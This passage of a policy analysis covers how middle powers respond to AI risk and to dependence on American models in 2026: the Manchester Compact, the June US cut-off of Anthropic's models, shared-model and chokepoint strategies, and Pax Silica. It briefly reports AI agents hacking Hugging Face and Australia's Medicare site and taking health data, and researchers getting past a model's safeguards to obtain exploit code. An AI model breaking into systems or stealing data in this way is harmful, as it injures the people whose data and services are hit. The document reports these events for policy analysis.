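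Britain has been preparing with individual partners. In October it renewed an AI security partnership with Canada (The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, 2026). The two governments will work on compatible security standards, compare how they evaluate models and consider exchanging staff. They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States. Burnham joined Macron's call in November, but the UK government's account of it, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), does not mention signing anything.

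On 30 November Burnham gave the plan a name, the "Manchester Compact", and told a parliamentary committee about the four guardrails that it should contain. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets them out:

- people can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
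- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham relied on a letter from AISI. The institute wrote that it was highly uncertain but believed AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, partly because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety methods will be good enough for much more capable systems, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*.

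Few people know what the compact will look like. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico article, reports that Burnham's team put the four principles together over the weekend before the hearing. One Labour MP called the approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Some officials see two stages. Technical standards, many of them already in development, would come first, and AI companies could largely police these themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it.

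The first stage is realistic. Standards for testing and reporting need no new regulator, so Britain can promote them without contradicting the Carolina Principles, which G20 leaders are due to adopt in Florida this December. AISI plans to publish details of its proposed standards before that meeting. The second stage needs the consent of G20 members that oppose it, the same obstacle that faced the attempt to ban landmines through the 1980 weapons convention. One person familiar with the British discussions already talks about a "coalition of the willing". That would avoid the veto but lose the G20's main advantage, which is that it includes both the United States and China.

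The leaders will meet in Manchester in November 2027, but Burnham told the committee that waiting until then to agree on safeguards would be too late.

### Does real coordination wait for a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), writing for Chatham House, argue that governments will coordinate seriously on AI only after a cross-border crisis. The G20's history supports this. Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair it, got the rich countries to strengthen financial regulation just after the 2008 crash, and Burnham hopes to use the same model.

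The numbers in the earlier worked example show why a crisis might help. Eight governments each gained 20 from an assessment that cost 100, and no fewer than six could hold together. Suppose a crisis raises each government's gain to 30. Four can now hold together, since each pays 25 and comes out 5 ahead, and if one left, the other three would have to pay 33.3 each and would give up. The group could also survive the American tariffs that broke it up before. With all eight paying and a tariff worth 10 on each, every member now comes out ahead:

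30 − 12.5 − 10 = 7.5

The timing of the Nordic call partly fits the argument. It came two months after OpenAI disclosed the hack of Hugging Face, and the text mentions AI systems that had recently broken into real-world systems. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed it and told the UN about a cross-border case, in which OpenAI's agents had hacked his country's Medicare website and taken health data. Burnham's interest also grew after an attack. In late November hackers, apparently with the help of AI, forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and a source told Politico that this was when he decided things were getting serious.

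But the leaders responded with declarations. If Wilkinson and colleagues would call the summer's hacks a crisis, that response counts against their argument, which would lead one to expect more from a cross-border crisis than the appeal and voluntary promises made so far. If the hacks were too small to count, the argument has not been tested yet. Chatham House itself called the Nordic text "just a call to action" in October, but added that it might be a promising sign that middle powers were building the tools and networks they need.

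The word "only" is too strong. Before any of these incidents, and without needing a disaster, the EU passed its AI Act, governments set up the network of testing institutes, and Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report. The argument is more convincing for what middle powers have not managed to do, such as agreeing on a capability threshold or getting Washington to accept outside inspectors.

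A crisis could also drive governments apart. In June, American officials decided that Anthropic's newest models were dangerous and barred foreigners from using them, a reaction Macron called "strictly nationalist". After the attack on its work and pensions ministry, Britain pressed for a G20 agreement, but most of the measures Burnham announced were for Britain alone: a cabinet committee, a review of every department's cyber defences and a national action plan.

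## Dependence on American models: the June 2026 cut-off and the plans for leverage

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government withdrew the order 18 days later. European officials had worried about an American "kill switch" for years, but this was the first time Washington had used one on AI models. Politicians and researchers then argued over how to make another cut-off less likely or less damaging.

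### Eighteen days in June

Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April Anthropic gave the first of them, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Financial Times, quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, reported that these included Canada, France, India, Japan and South Korea.

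| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from both new models |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 |
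| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, though Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and wanted the models locked down until the government's own security systems were stronger.

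A South Korean company's alleged ties to China may also have played a part. Tom Reed, interviewing Leicht for the 80,000 Hours podcast, mentioned a Wired report that Anthropic had given Mythos to SK Telecom, which the administration accused of having Chinese links.

The order did not cover Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that its other models were unaffected, so the organisations that joined on 2 June should have kept the older model, but they lost any prospect of using the new one. Tech Policy Press reports that when Commerce relaxed the rules on 26 June, it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American, and at the end of the month it was still negotiating access for its partners abroad.

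OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company limited the model's first release at the government's request, and that this should not become the normal way to release models. About 20 partners got access, and the government approved each one, according to The Next Web (2026). The government later dropped this restriction as well.

Leicht thinks Washington gave allies almost no thought, and that officials used export controls to address a domestic security worry because nothing else worked as fast. Leicht also told 80,000 Hours that the Fable order did not favour the American market, since Americans lost the model too. That is right about Fable 5, but less convincing about Mythos 5, which American organisations got back first, or Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations in September.

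### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, in confidence and without warning, that the company needs a licence to export something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Yet the order applied to people from every foreign country, including allies.

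It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's questions counts as exporting a model. American rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights or source code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign company might train its own model on millions of these answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this argument weak, because the same rules exempt finished software even though an expert can work out its source code with enough effort.

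A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. The doubts about the order are little comfort to other governments, because Anthropic disagreed with it and still obeyed within hours. A court ruling months later would have been little use to a hospital that needed the model that week.

### What allies asked for

Two days after the order, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be doing something wrong if they did not "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The French AI and Digital Council called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal in *Dependence Day?* (2026).

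According to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, used the episode to argue against regulation, criticising Britain for putting safety rules ahead of building competitive AI.

The European Commission objected mainly to how Washington had treated Europe. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, accepted that powerful models might need controls but said these should not discriminate against trusted partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). At the G7 summit on 17 June, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen even praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. Emmanuel Macron pressed Trump harder, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. He also promised more money for France's own industry.

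Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give chosen countries or companies access to the best American models. It would have helped with cyber defence. But it would also have let Washington decide who counted as trusted, and governments on the list would have had a new reason not to annoy Washington.

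### Why dependence weakens rule-making

Chatham House warns that countries that align themselves with an AI superpower may have to adopt its standards and rules, even where those conflict with what their own people want. A government that fears losing access to American models may leave a rule unenforced even if Washington has not demanded it.

Suppose that enforcing a rule against an American developer is worth 10 to a government, and that losing the best American models would cost it 200. The government should hold back if it thinks enforcement raises the chance of losing them by more than:

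10 ÷ 200 = 5 percentage points

Before June, most governments would probably have put that chance close to zero. They now know that Washington can cut off every ally in an evening, and even a small risk matters when the loss is large. Britain refused to sign the Nordic call for control of frontier models because it feared alienating the White House while its testers needed American access, which fits this reasoning.

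The European Commission's behaviour fits less well. It gained its enforcement powers on schedule seven weeks after the cut-off, and has since sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. But questions are a mild step, and unlikely to provoke the United States into cutting off Europe. The June order was also not a punishment for foreign rules, so while it showed that Washington could cut off access, it is only weak evidence that Washington would do so over a fine.

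If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a dangerous model, Europeans would lose access to it just as they lost access to Fable 5, but this time they would blame Brussels.

A government can make a cut-off less harmful by having a good alternative, or less likely by controlling something the United States needs. How much either helps depends on how AI develops.

### Carnegie's four worlds

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, 2026) sorts possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap alternatives. One of these futures is Chokepoint World. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. In this future, progress is fast and the premium is large. A few American companies have systems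 that nobody can copy, and Washington has both the means and the motive to ration them.

The names of the other three worlds fit the remaining combinations of the two variables. The implications for a government that wants to enforce its own rules follow fairly directly from these variables.

| World | Progress | Gap | Position of a middle power that enforces rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Safest, because it can replace an American model cheaply |
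| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Fairly safe from a cut-off, but in trouble if its businesses adopt AI slowly |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Exposed, but with time to negotiate or build an alternative |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Most exposed, unless the United States needs something from it |

People who lost Fable 5 in June could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models, and the gap between Fable 5 and the best of these was modest. Anthropic said there was no gap on the task that alarmed the government. Washington cut off access anyway, which suggests that a small gap offers less protection than the table implies if officials believe the gap is large.

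The two variables also affect each other, as Winter-Levy acknowledges. Suppose the best alternative always trails the frontier by six months. With the doubling times of four to seven months that the UN panel cited, the leading system could handle software tasks longer than the alternative could by a factor of:

2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8 at the slower rate

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 at the faster rate

An alternative can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. This is a good reason to take Chokepoint World seriously even while open models, most of the best of which are Chinese, are only months behind.

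Winter-Levy recommends seeking leverage at chokepoints because such leverage is valuable in almost every future and most valuable in the dangerous ones. Building a frontier model makes much less sense if the gap between frontier models and free ones stays small, because the builders would spend heavily on a model only slightly better than one they could get for free.

### Building a shared frontier model

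The most direct answer to dependence would be for several middle powers to build a frontier model together. Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, but admits that the numbers are rough.

More than half of the budget would go on computing. Leicht assumes the project would need about 3 million of the most advanced chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, at a cost of $275–300 billion. Another $25 billion would buy up roughly half of the existing industry, including teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere. That leaves $175–200 billion for everything else.

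The project would spend an average of $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the more than $700 billion in capital spending that five American companies planned for 2026. Leicht considers this comparison misleading because American companies need most of their computers to serve their many customers, while a new project could spend its first years on research. The better benchmark is what a single leading American developer plans to build, and Leicht's budget roughly matches that.

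The coalition would be small for its budget. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees, and expects a core of the EU, Canada and Australia. Split equally among their 520 million or so people, the cost would be about $960 a person, or $240 a year. It would rise to about $1,050 a person if Canada left and to more than $7,000 if the EU left, which would end the project. Only the EU's contribution is indispensable, but it would have to come from 27 governments with different interests.

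Free-riding is less of a problem here than with a scientific report, because the owners can refuse to share the model with countries that did not pay. The greater danger is that the United States persuades members to leave. Leicht imagines it promising a close ally large data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving the project. The proposed remedy is for members to commit most of their money, staff and computing irrevocably in advance. They would own shares in the resulting company but lose their investment if they left early.

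A coalition would also need American permission to get its first chips. The chips in Leicht's estimate are Blackwell-class, named after a design by the American company Nvidia, and the US government has already shown that it will use licences to control exports of Nvidia's chips. The project would therefore be exposed to American controls on chips for its first years, even though it is meant to escape another American export control.

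Leicht does not expect governments to agree to any of this soon, and told 80,000 Hours that no treasury would happily pay its share today, because there is no clear business case and the United States could press the members to stop. The essay invites readers to take it either as a plan or as proof that the plan is absurd. The blogger guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, admired the essay but worried that it could become an excuse for doing nothing.

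Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford suggested to Nolan that Europe could take the cheaper course of building smaller, more efficient models, since a performance gap of a few percentage points may not justify an all-out race. Reed raised a related idea with Leicht, which was to build an open model that stays about four months behind the frontier. Leicht answered that staying four months behind without copying the leaders costs almost as much as leading, and that copying them requires the access the project is trying to do without. Washington would also object to a project that gave away American companies' best capabilities every four months.

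These objections are strong if the aim is to match the United States, but weaker if it is to make a cut-off bearable. A hospital that lost Fable 5 would be much better off with a model from four months earlier than with none, and its government would have less to fear from enforcing a rule.

A shared frontier model would also change what its owners could offer in a treaty. They would have a developer to put under binding rules, which no middle power has now. But hundreds of billions of their dollars would depend on the model's success, so they would probably become less keen on rules that slowed it down.

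### Bargaining with chokepoints

Some middle powers already control things that American AI companies need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI chips use. Building this kind of leverage from nothing would take decades.

Using this leverage would be very expensive. Leicht calls it "economically suicidal" but adds that governments might do it if the next few years went badly enough. South Korea would give up sales by two of its largest companies, and Micron, their American competitor, would be eager to fill some of the orders.

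A Korean embargo would also work faster than a Dutch one. It would hurt within months because every new AI chip needs new memory, while chip factories could keep using the Dutch machines they already have. Washington could retaliate through the same supply chain, since American export rules cover some chip equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, as Brookings points out.

The temptation to defect is strong because the costs fall unevenly. If the eight middle powers agreed to withhold chip equipment and memory, the Netherlands and South Korea would bear most of the lost revenue, while India and Canada would lose very little. The United States could badly weaken the embargo by winning over just one of the two suppliers. The other six countries could offer the suppliers compensation, but they would have to agree on it before Washington made its own offer.

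A threat to delay deliveries of machines if hospitals are cut off is believable because it is a proportionate response to a specific act, and a government might never have to carry it out. A threat to stop the world's chip production until OpenAI improves its testing would sound like a bluff. Chokepoints are therefore better for protecting access than for imposing safety rules. They could still help with rules indirectly, because a government confident of its access can enforce its own laws with less fear.

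Leicht prefers a friendlier version that more countries could use. A government would let an American developer build data centres quickly and ask in return for the same models that American customers get. The main attraction for the developer is speed. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a large data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months, and that a country that could offer a gigawatt within one to two years would have a good basis for a deal. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. If the cost grows in proportion to size, the same delay would cost a one-gigawatt data centre more than $5 billion.

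Leicht would make these deals with companies rather than with the US government, because Washington can tie a government agreement to unrelated disputes. In December 2025, the US brought food standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain. A developer with billions invested abroad would also have its own reason to lobby against the next cut-off.

So far this is mostly theory. Leicht knew of no deal that guaranteed equal access to frontier models, and expected such guarantees to cover ordinary commercial products more easily than a model like Mythos 5. To get a model like that, companies abroad would have to meet American security standards, including limits on their ties to China. The arrangement would also give the host country a reason to be lenient with the developer. A government that had just promised a developer fast permits and cheap power might hesitate to investigate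 it.

### The proposal to halt superintelligence

Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, a campaign group, propose that middle powers use their leverage together to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Leicht describes their paper as an honest account of what this would take, including a threat to sabotage critical digital infrastructure in the United States if it refused.

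Leicht's objection is mostly about incentives. The plan gives members no way to back down partway, and any member that abandoned it could expect a large reward from Washington. Voters would also have to accept serious economic and military risks for a global mission whose benefits to their own country are indirect. Leicht adds that if the idea caught on, Americans would come to see AI safety as a foreign attempt to get around their elections.

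The incentive problem is worse for a halt than for the other two plans. A halt would protect every country, including those that refused to help, so a government could take Washington's reward and still hope that the others succeeded. A country that leaves a shared-model project at least loses the model. Japan and South Korea would also be threatening the country that defends them. The coalition would have to stop China too, because a halt that applied only to American developers would give China the lead.

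The best argument for the proposal is the scale of the danger its supporters fear. If uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, preventing it is worth a trade war or even a broken alliance, and "indirect" understates the benefit of staying alive. Leicht argues that even if the danger is real, governments would not hold together long enough to prevent it, and that safety advocates would do more good by helping their countries prepare for misuse and economic disruption.

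Leicht concedes that middle powers might try to stop AI development if they felt threatened enough. A severe disaster could lead them to try, because each government would have more to gain from a halt. But the proposal needs governments to agree on a threat beforehand, and a disaster would be a poor time to improvise one against a nuclear power. After the June cut-off, governments asked for more access to American models and came no closer to such an agreement.

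### What governments have actually pooled

The EU has made the largest commitment on paper. On 3 June, nine days before the cut-off, the Commission proposed a package of laws to support European chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. One of the laws is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The package has an investment target of €422 billion ($490 billion), almost exactly the price of Leicht's shared model, but spread over ten years and several industries. This averages $49 billion a year, compared with $125 billion a year for the model alone. Nolan reported in June that the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from.

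After the cut-off, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Pooling would cost far less than developing a frontier model and could begin with existing data centres. It would be a modest start, since the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing power, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Nolan cites.

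Canada has looked for partners more actively than most. It has worked with Norway on sovereign technology and with Britain on AI security, and Carney spent 45 minutes discussing AI with Macron on the night of the cut-off. These contacts help governments compare tests and plan together, but they do not provide a fallback model. Newsday (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez of Cohere urged democracies at the G7 to make sure that they produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. Producing the second most capable is a more realistic aim than matching the United States, but it would still need funding.

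Governments have found ordinary software easier to replace than frontier models. The European Parliament has switched from Google to Qwant, a French search engine, and Germany, France and the Netherlands have moved some public services off Microsoft. These switches are worth making, and they show that habits can change.

Dependence may have affected even the EU's package. Under the proposed rules, only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control, and suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said pressure from Washington had led the Commission to weaken its plans to buy European.

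## Pressure and offers from Washington: trade threats and Pax Silica

Caffarra's charge that American pressure weakened a European plan is common but hard to check, because American officials complain about many foreign technology rules and governments often have their own reasons to soften them. The best evidence that AI rules split allies from Washington would be a case where the United States punished a country for an AI rule, or where a country gave one up to avoid punishment.

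One of the two big trade disputes of summer 2026 began with Google's search results and app store, and the other was about Canadian trade. They fit neither description. By that summer, six of the eight middle powers had joined Pax Silica.

### Threats, demands and tariffs

| Target | What Washington did | Kind of pressure | What it objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, December 2025 | Raised food standards in talks on a technology agreement | Demand | Food rules |
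| EU, April 2026 | Warned Brussels against more technology regulation | Warning | AI and other technology rules |
| EU, July 2026 | Announced a trade investigation and a tariff | Threat | A fine on Google |
| Canada, August 2026 | Put a 50% tariff on $20 billion of goods | Measure | Canadian retaliation in an earlier tariff dispute |

Only the April warning concerned AI rules directly. In it, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, told an audience in Brussels that EU regulation was pushing American companies away and that Europe was falling years behind, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). He was making a prediction about investment and threatened no penalty.

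The threat in July was much sharper. It came a day after the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The fine included €460 million for favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services in search results, and €430 million for stopping app developers from steering users to cheaper offers outside the Google Play store. On 24 July Trump wrote that the EU would "pay a very big price", as The Straits Times' *Trump says EU to pay ‘very big price’ for Google fine* reports. He said he would immediately open an investigation under Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act, which lets Washington retaliate with tariffs against foreign practices it considers discriminatory.

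Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had already called the fine a "real risk" to the stability of transatlantic trade. A 2025 agreement had lowered American duties on European cars, so the EU had something to lose. A tariff can also quickly cost more than the fine that provoked it. An extra duty of just 1% on €89 billion of goods a year comes to:

0.01 × €89 billion = €890 million a year

The dispute over Google's fine, a one-time payment, had nothing to do with AI models. But the Commission also enforces the AI Act, and Washington is unlikely to react more calmly to a fine on OpenAI.

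Canada faced actual tariffs. In July Trump announced duties on Canadian goods such as wine, hockey sticks and cement, and the two governments negotiated until 21 August to avoid them. A deal seemed close, and Investing News Network's *Canada-US Trade Deal Collapses, Ford Calls for Critical Minerals Cutoff* (2026) reports that it would have halved American tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium to 25% and on cars to 12.5%.

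Prime Minister Mark Carney said he walked away because the Americans had added new terms in the final hours. One would have restricted Canada's ability to make trade deals with other countries. Others concerned rules on Canadian and French-language content on streaming services, subsidies for publishing and film, and bilingual labels, according to Mint's *Canada-US trade war*.

NPR's *U.S.-Canada trade talks collapse minutes before deadline for tariffs to take effect* (2026) quotes a statement in which Greer instead blamed "new demands and walk backs" by Canada and did not address the limit on trade deals. Business Standard's *US, Canada fall deeper into trade war with new tariffs* reports that he also presented the tariffs as a response to a year of Canadian retaliation.

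The tariff covers about 5% of what Canada sells to the United States. If Canada kept shipping the same amount, the bill would be:

0.5 × $20 billion = $10 billion a year

That is roughly ten times the Google fine. Washington left out oil, gas, potash and critical minerals, all of which American industry needs. This supports the argument that controlling a necessary supply protects a country, at least for that supply.

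The Canadian sticking points include no AI rules, but the demand about trade deals matters for AI cooperation because Carney's strategy depends on building different coalitions for different issues. A country that needed American consent to take on new trade partners would find it harder to offer them anything in return for cooperating on AI, though it could still sign a declaration.

Washington has put pressure on Britain mainly through technology that Britain wants. Leicht's example of food standards fits this pattern, as does the White House's request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from AISI, although officials cited security as the reason for the request. The US Commerce Department has responded to South Korea's AI law by advising American companies on how to comply.

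Ten American technology lobby groups sent US trade negotiators 260 complaints about rules in more than 40 countries, according to a count reported by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a research institute that favours stronger regulation. The groups complained most often about limits on moving data across borders, followed by taxes on digital services and rules for cloud computing. Canada, the EU and Brazil were among those that drew the most complaints.

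These are requests from companies, and they become American pressure only if negotiators take them up. The order of the complaints seems to reflect how many companies each rule affects. A data rule or a digital tax costs thousands of American firms money every day, while a duty to test frontier models applies to a handful of developers, most of which already test. AI safety rules may have escaped retaliation so far partly because few companies would gain much from fighting them.

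### What Pax Silica members sign and receive

Seven countries launched Pax Silica in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The State Department said its aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could exploit that reliance to pressure their customers.

The Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration* reproduces the founding text, which is short and mostly about supply chains. Members encourage joint projects, from mineral refining to frontier models. They agree that it is important to cooperate in enforcing their own policies to keep sensitive technology from hostile actors. They also intend to act against dumping and overcapacity, which in practice means mostly Chinese exports. They "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology.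 The text does not require members to drop or delay any AI law.

So far members have received little. At the June summit Helberg announced Pax Pass, a system to speed checked shipments of AI goods through Panama, with $50 million in American funding, according to The Tribune's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*. (Bean gives $50 billion, probably a slip.) Helberg also announced the Foundry School, an advanced manufacturing training programme with Stanford University. Bean supports Pax Silica but found few tangible results by the summer. An industrial park in the Philippines and an investment fund with Japanese, Singaporean and Emirati money still needed firm commitments from companies.

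The June summit also produced the text that comes closest to AI regulation, the Declaration on AI Opportunity, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The 35 signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", plan to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, and want private companies to lead. They will explore exporting AI technology together.

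Helberg took this to mean that "the future of AI will not be determined by who regulates first" (Business Standard's *India, 34 others sign statement on AI opportunity at Pax Silica Summit* (2026)). But the statement does not define pro-innovation regulation, and hardly any government would call its own rules anti-innovation. A country could sign the statement and still require developers to test their models. India and Japan have confirmed that they signed.

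The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November is more specific. The United States signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the full text, which defines two things that the signatories will protect together:

- **Sensitive technologies** are goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft or misuse could give an adversary a military advantage or economic leverage, or endanger the signatories' security.
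- **Critical infrastructure** is the ports, networks, energy systems and digital platforms that those supply chains depend on.

The signatories also plan five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks". If Washington wants to use Pax Silica as a channel for complaints about AI rules, this group is the obvious place to do it. For now the pact is not binding and comes with no money, according to Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*. The signatories also did not settle on a name for the technology. The text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, which a footnote defines, for some participants, as artificial intelligence.

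### The American AI Exports Program

Countries can also buy American AI without joining anything. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) sets out what the American AI Exports Program offers to foreign buyers:

- packages of American technology that include products from the buyer's own leading AI companies
- loans and other finance, including a new fund at the World Bank
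- volunteers from a branch of the Peace Corps who help public services use AI
- American-led work on common standards for AI agents

The first of these addresses the worry that buying American means giving up on domestic companies. A French or Indian developer could supply one layer of a system that runs on American chips. Buyers can also keep sensitive data inside their borders.

Kratsios calls this "real AI sovereignty". He told the New Delhi summit that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country because the technology was too complex, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). But keeping data at home does not give a country control over the model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can still update or withdraw it.

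### Which of the eight have joined

| | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | December 2025 | November 2026 |
| Japan | December 2025 | November 2026 |
| South Korea | December 2025 | November 2026 |
| Singapore | December 2025 | November 2026 |
| India | February 2026 | November 2026 |
| European Union | June 2026 | Had not signed by 16 November 2026 |
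| France | Only through the EU | No |
| Canada | No, though it was a guest at the launch | No |

The EU took months to decide whether to join Pax Silica. Member states approved its accession only after American reassurances, and eastern members wanted guarantees that they would get AI chips, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*. Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Sweden and Finland have also signed separately. This lets Washington deal directly with the Dutch government, which controls exports of ASML's machines. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a common chip policy already weakens its bargaining position.

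The San Francisco Declaration was harder for the EU to accept. Key4biz reports that EU officials had reservations about its vague definitions, its use of the word "superintelligence" and its possible effect on the EU's freedom to regulate. Even so, the Italian press expected the EU to sign within days, together with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands.

### Did American pressure change any rules?

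Trump's threat against the EU on 24 July 2026 cannot have caused the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July and delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, eight months before it fined Google.

Earlier American complaints may have contributed. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gives a more ordinary explanation. Officials outside the United States wanted AI to revive their sluggish economies and lost interest in new regulation. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives is far more critical of the result, but it also points to fear of losing investment, which companies can heighten without help from the White House.

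Canada's Bill C-27, which would have regulated AI and privacy, is a similar case. The bill died after years of controversy, which the institute blames on an industry-dominated consultation. That is evidence of lobbying within Canada, with little bearing on American trade pressure.

There is better evidence that Washington's influence caused Britain's absence from the Nordic call, but it rests on one anonymous account, and Britain gave up only a signature on a non-binding text.

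Rules that survived US pressure are easier to find. The Commission's powers over AI models began on schedule nine days after Trump's threat, but this took no courage. The formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October are better evidence of courage, because officials chose to send them. The Google fine is stronger evidence still. Trump said he had "consistently warned" the EU about such conduct, so the Commission imposed the fine knowing roughly what to expect.

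Canada gave up the most to keep its rules. It turned down lower tariffs on steel and cars, and accepted new ones on other goods, partly to protect its language and cultural policies. Carney said it did so because of the American demands, which makes the link between those demands and Canada's refusal unusually clear. Canada signed the Nordic call a month later, and in November it published the Paris Call in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Tariffs deter a government only while it can still avoid them, and Canada was already subject to them.

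Strict AI rules do not seem to strain a country's relations with Washington, though there are too few cases to prove much. The EU has the toughest duties for frontier developers, and the United States welcomed it into Pax Silica five weeks before the Commission could enforce them. South Korea, whose AI law also covers the largest models, was a founding member. Canada has only a voluntary code for frontier developers, yet it has the worst relations with Washington of the eight.

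Singapore also kept its place in Pax Silica after signing the Nordic call. It joined the call in September and the San Francisco Declaration in November. Helberg has said that Washington is considering coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure, but has not decided how. A government could work on those problems without quarrelling with the United States.

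There are two reasons for caution. Pressure works best when it keeps a government from proposing a rule at all, which leaves no record of anything dropped or softened. The Commission also has yet to penalise an American developer under the AI Act.

### What membership is worth

The American argument for Pax Silica is that countries should specialise. Helberg warned that "digital sovereignty", the attempt to own every layer of the technology, could end in "synchronized mediocrity". On this view, a country becomes secure by encouraging companies to build something its partners need, while strict rules give it nothing to trade. Startmag reports that Helberg also considers the G7 and similar forums poorly suited to managing the AI economy.

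The Dutch example supports the case for joining Pax Silica. The Netherlands gets its influence from ASML, which became indispensable by doing one thing better than anyone else while buying almost everything else from abroad. Europe also needs Nvidia's chips, whatever it thinks of American policy. A European government that refused to join would still depend on those chips and would have one fewer forum in which to ask for more.

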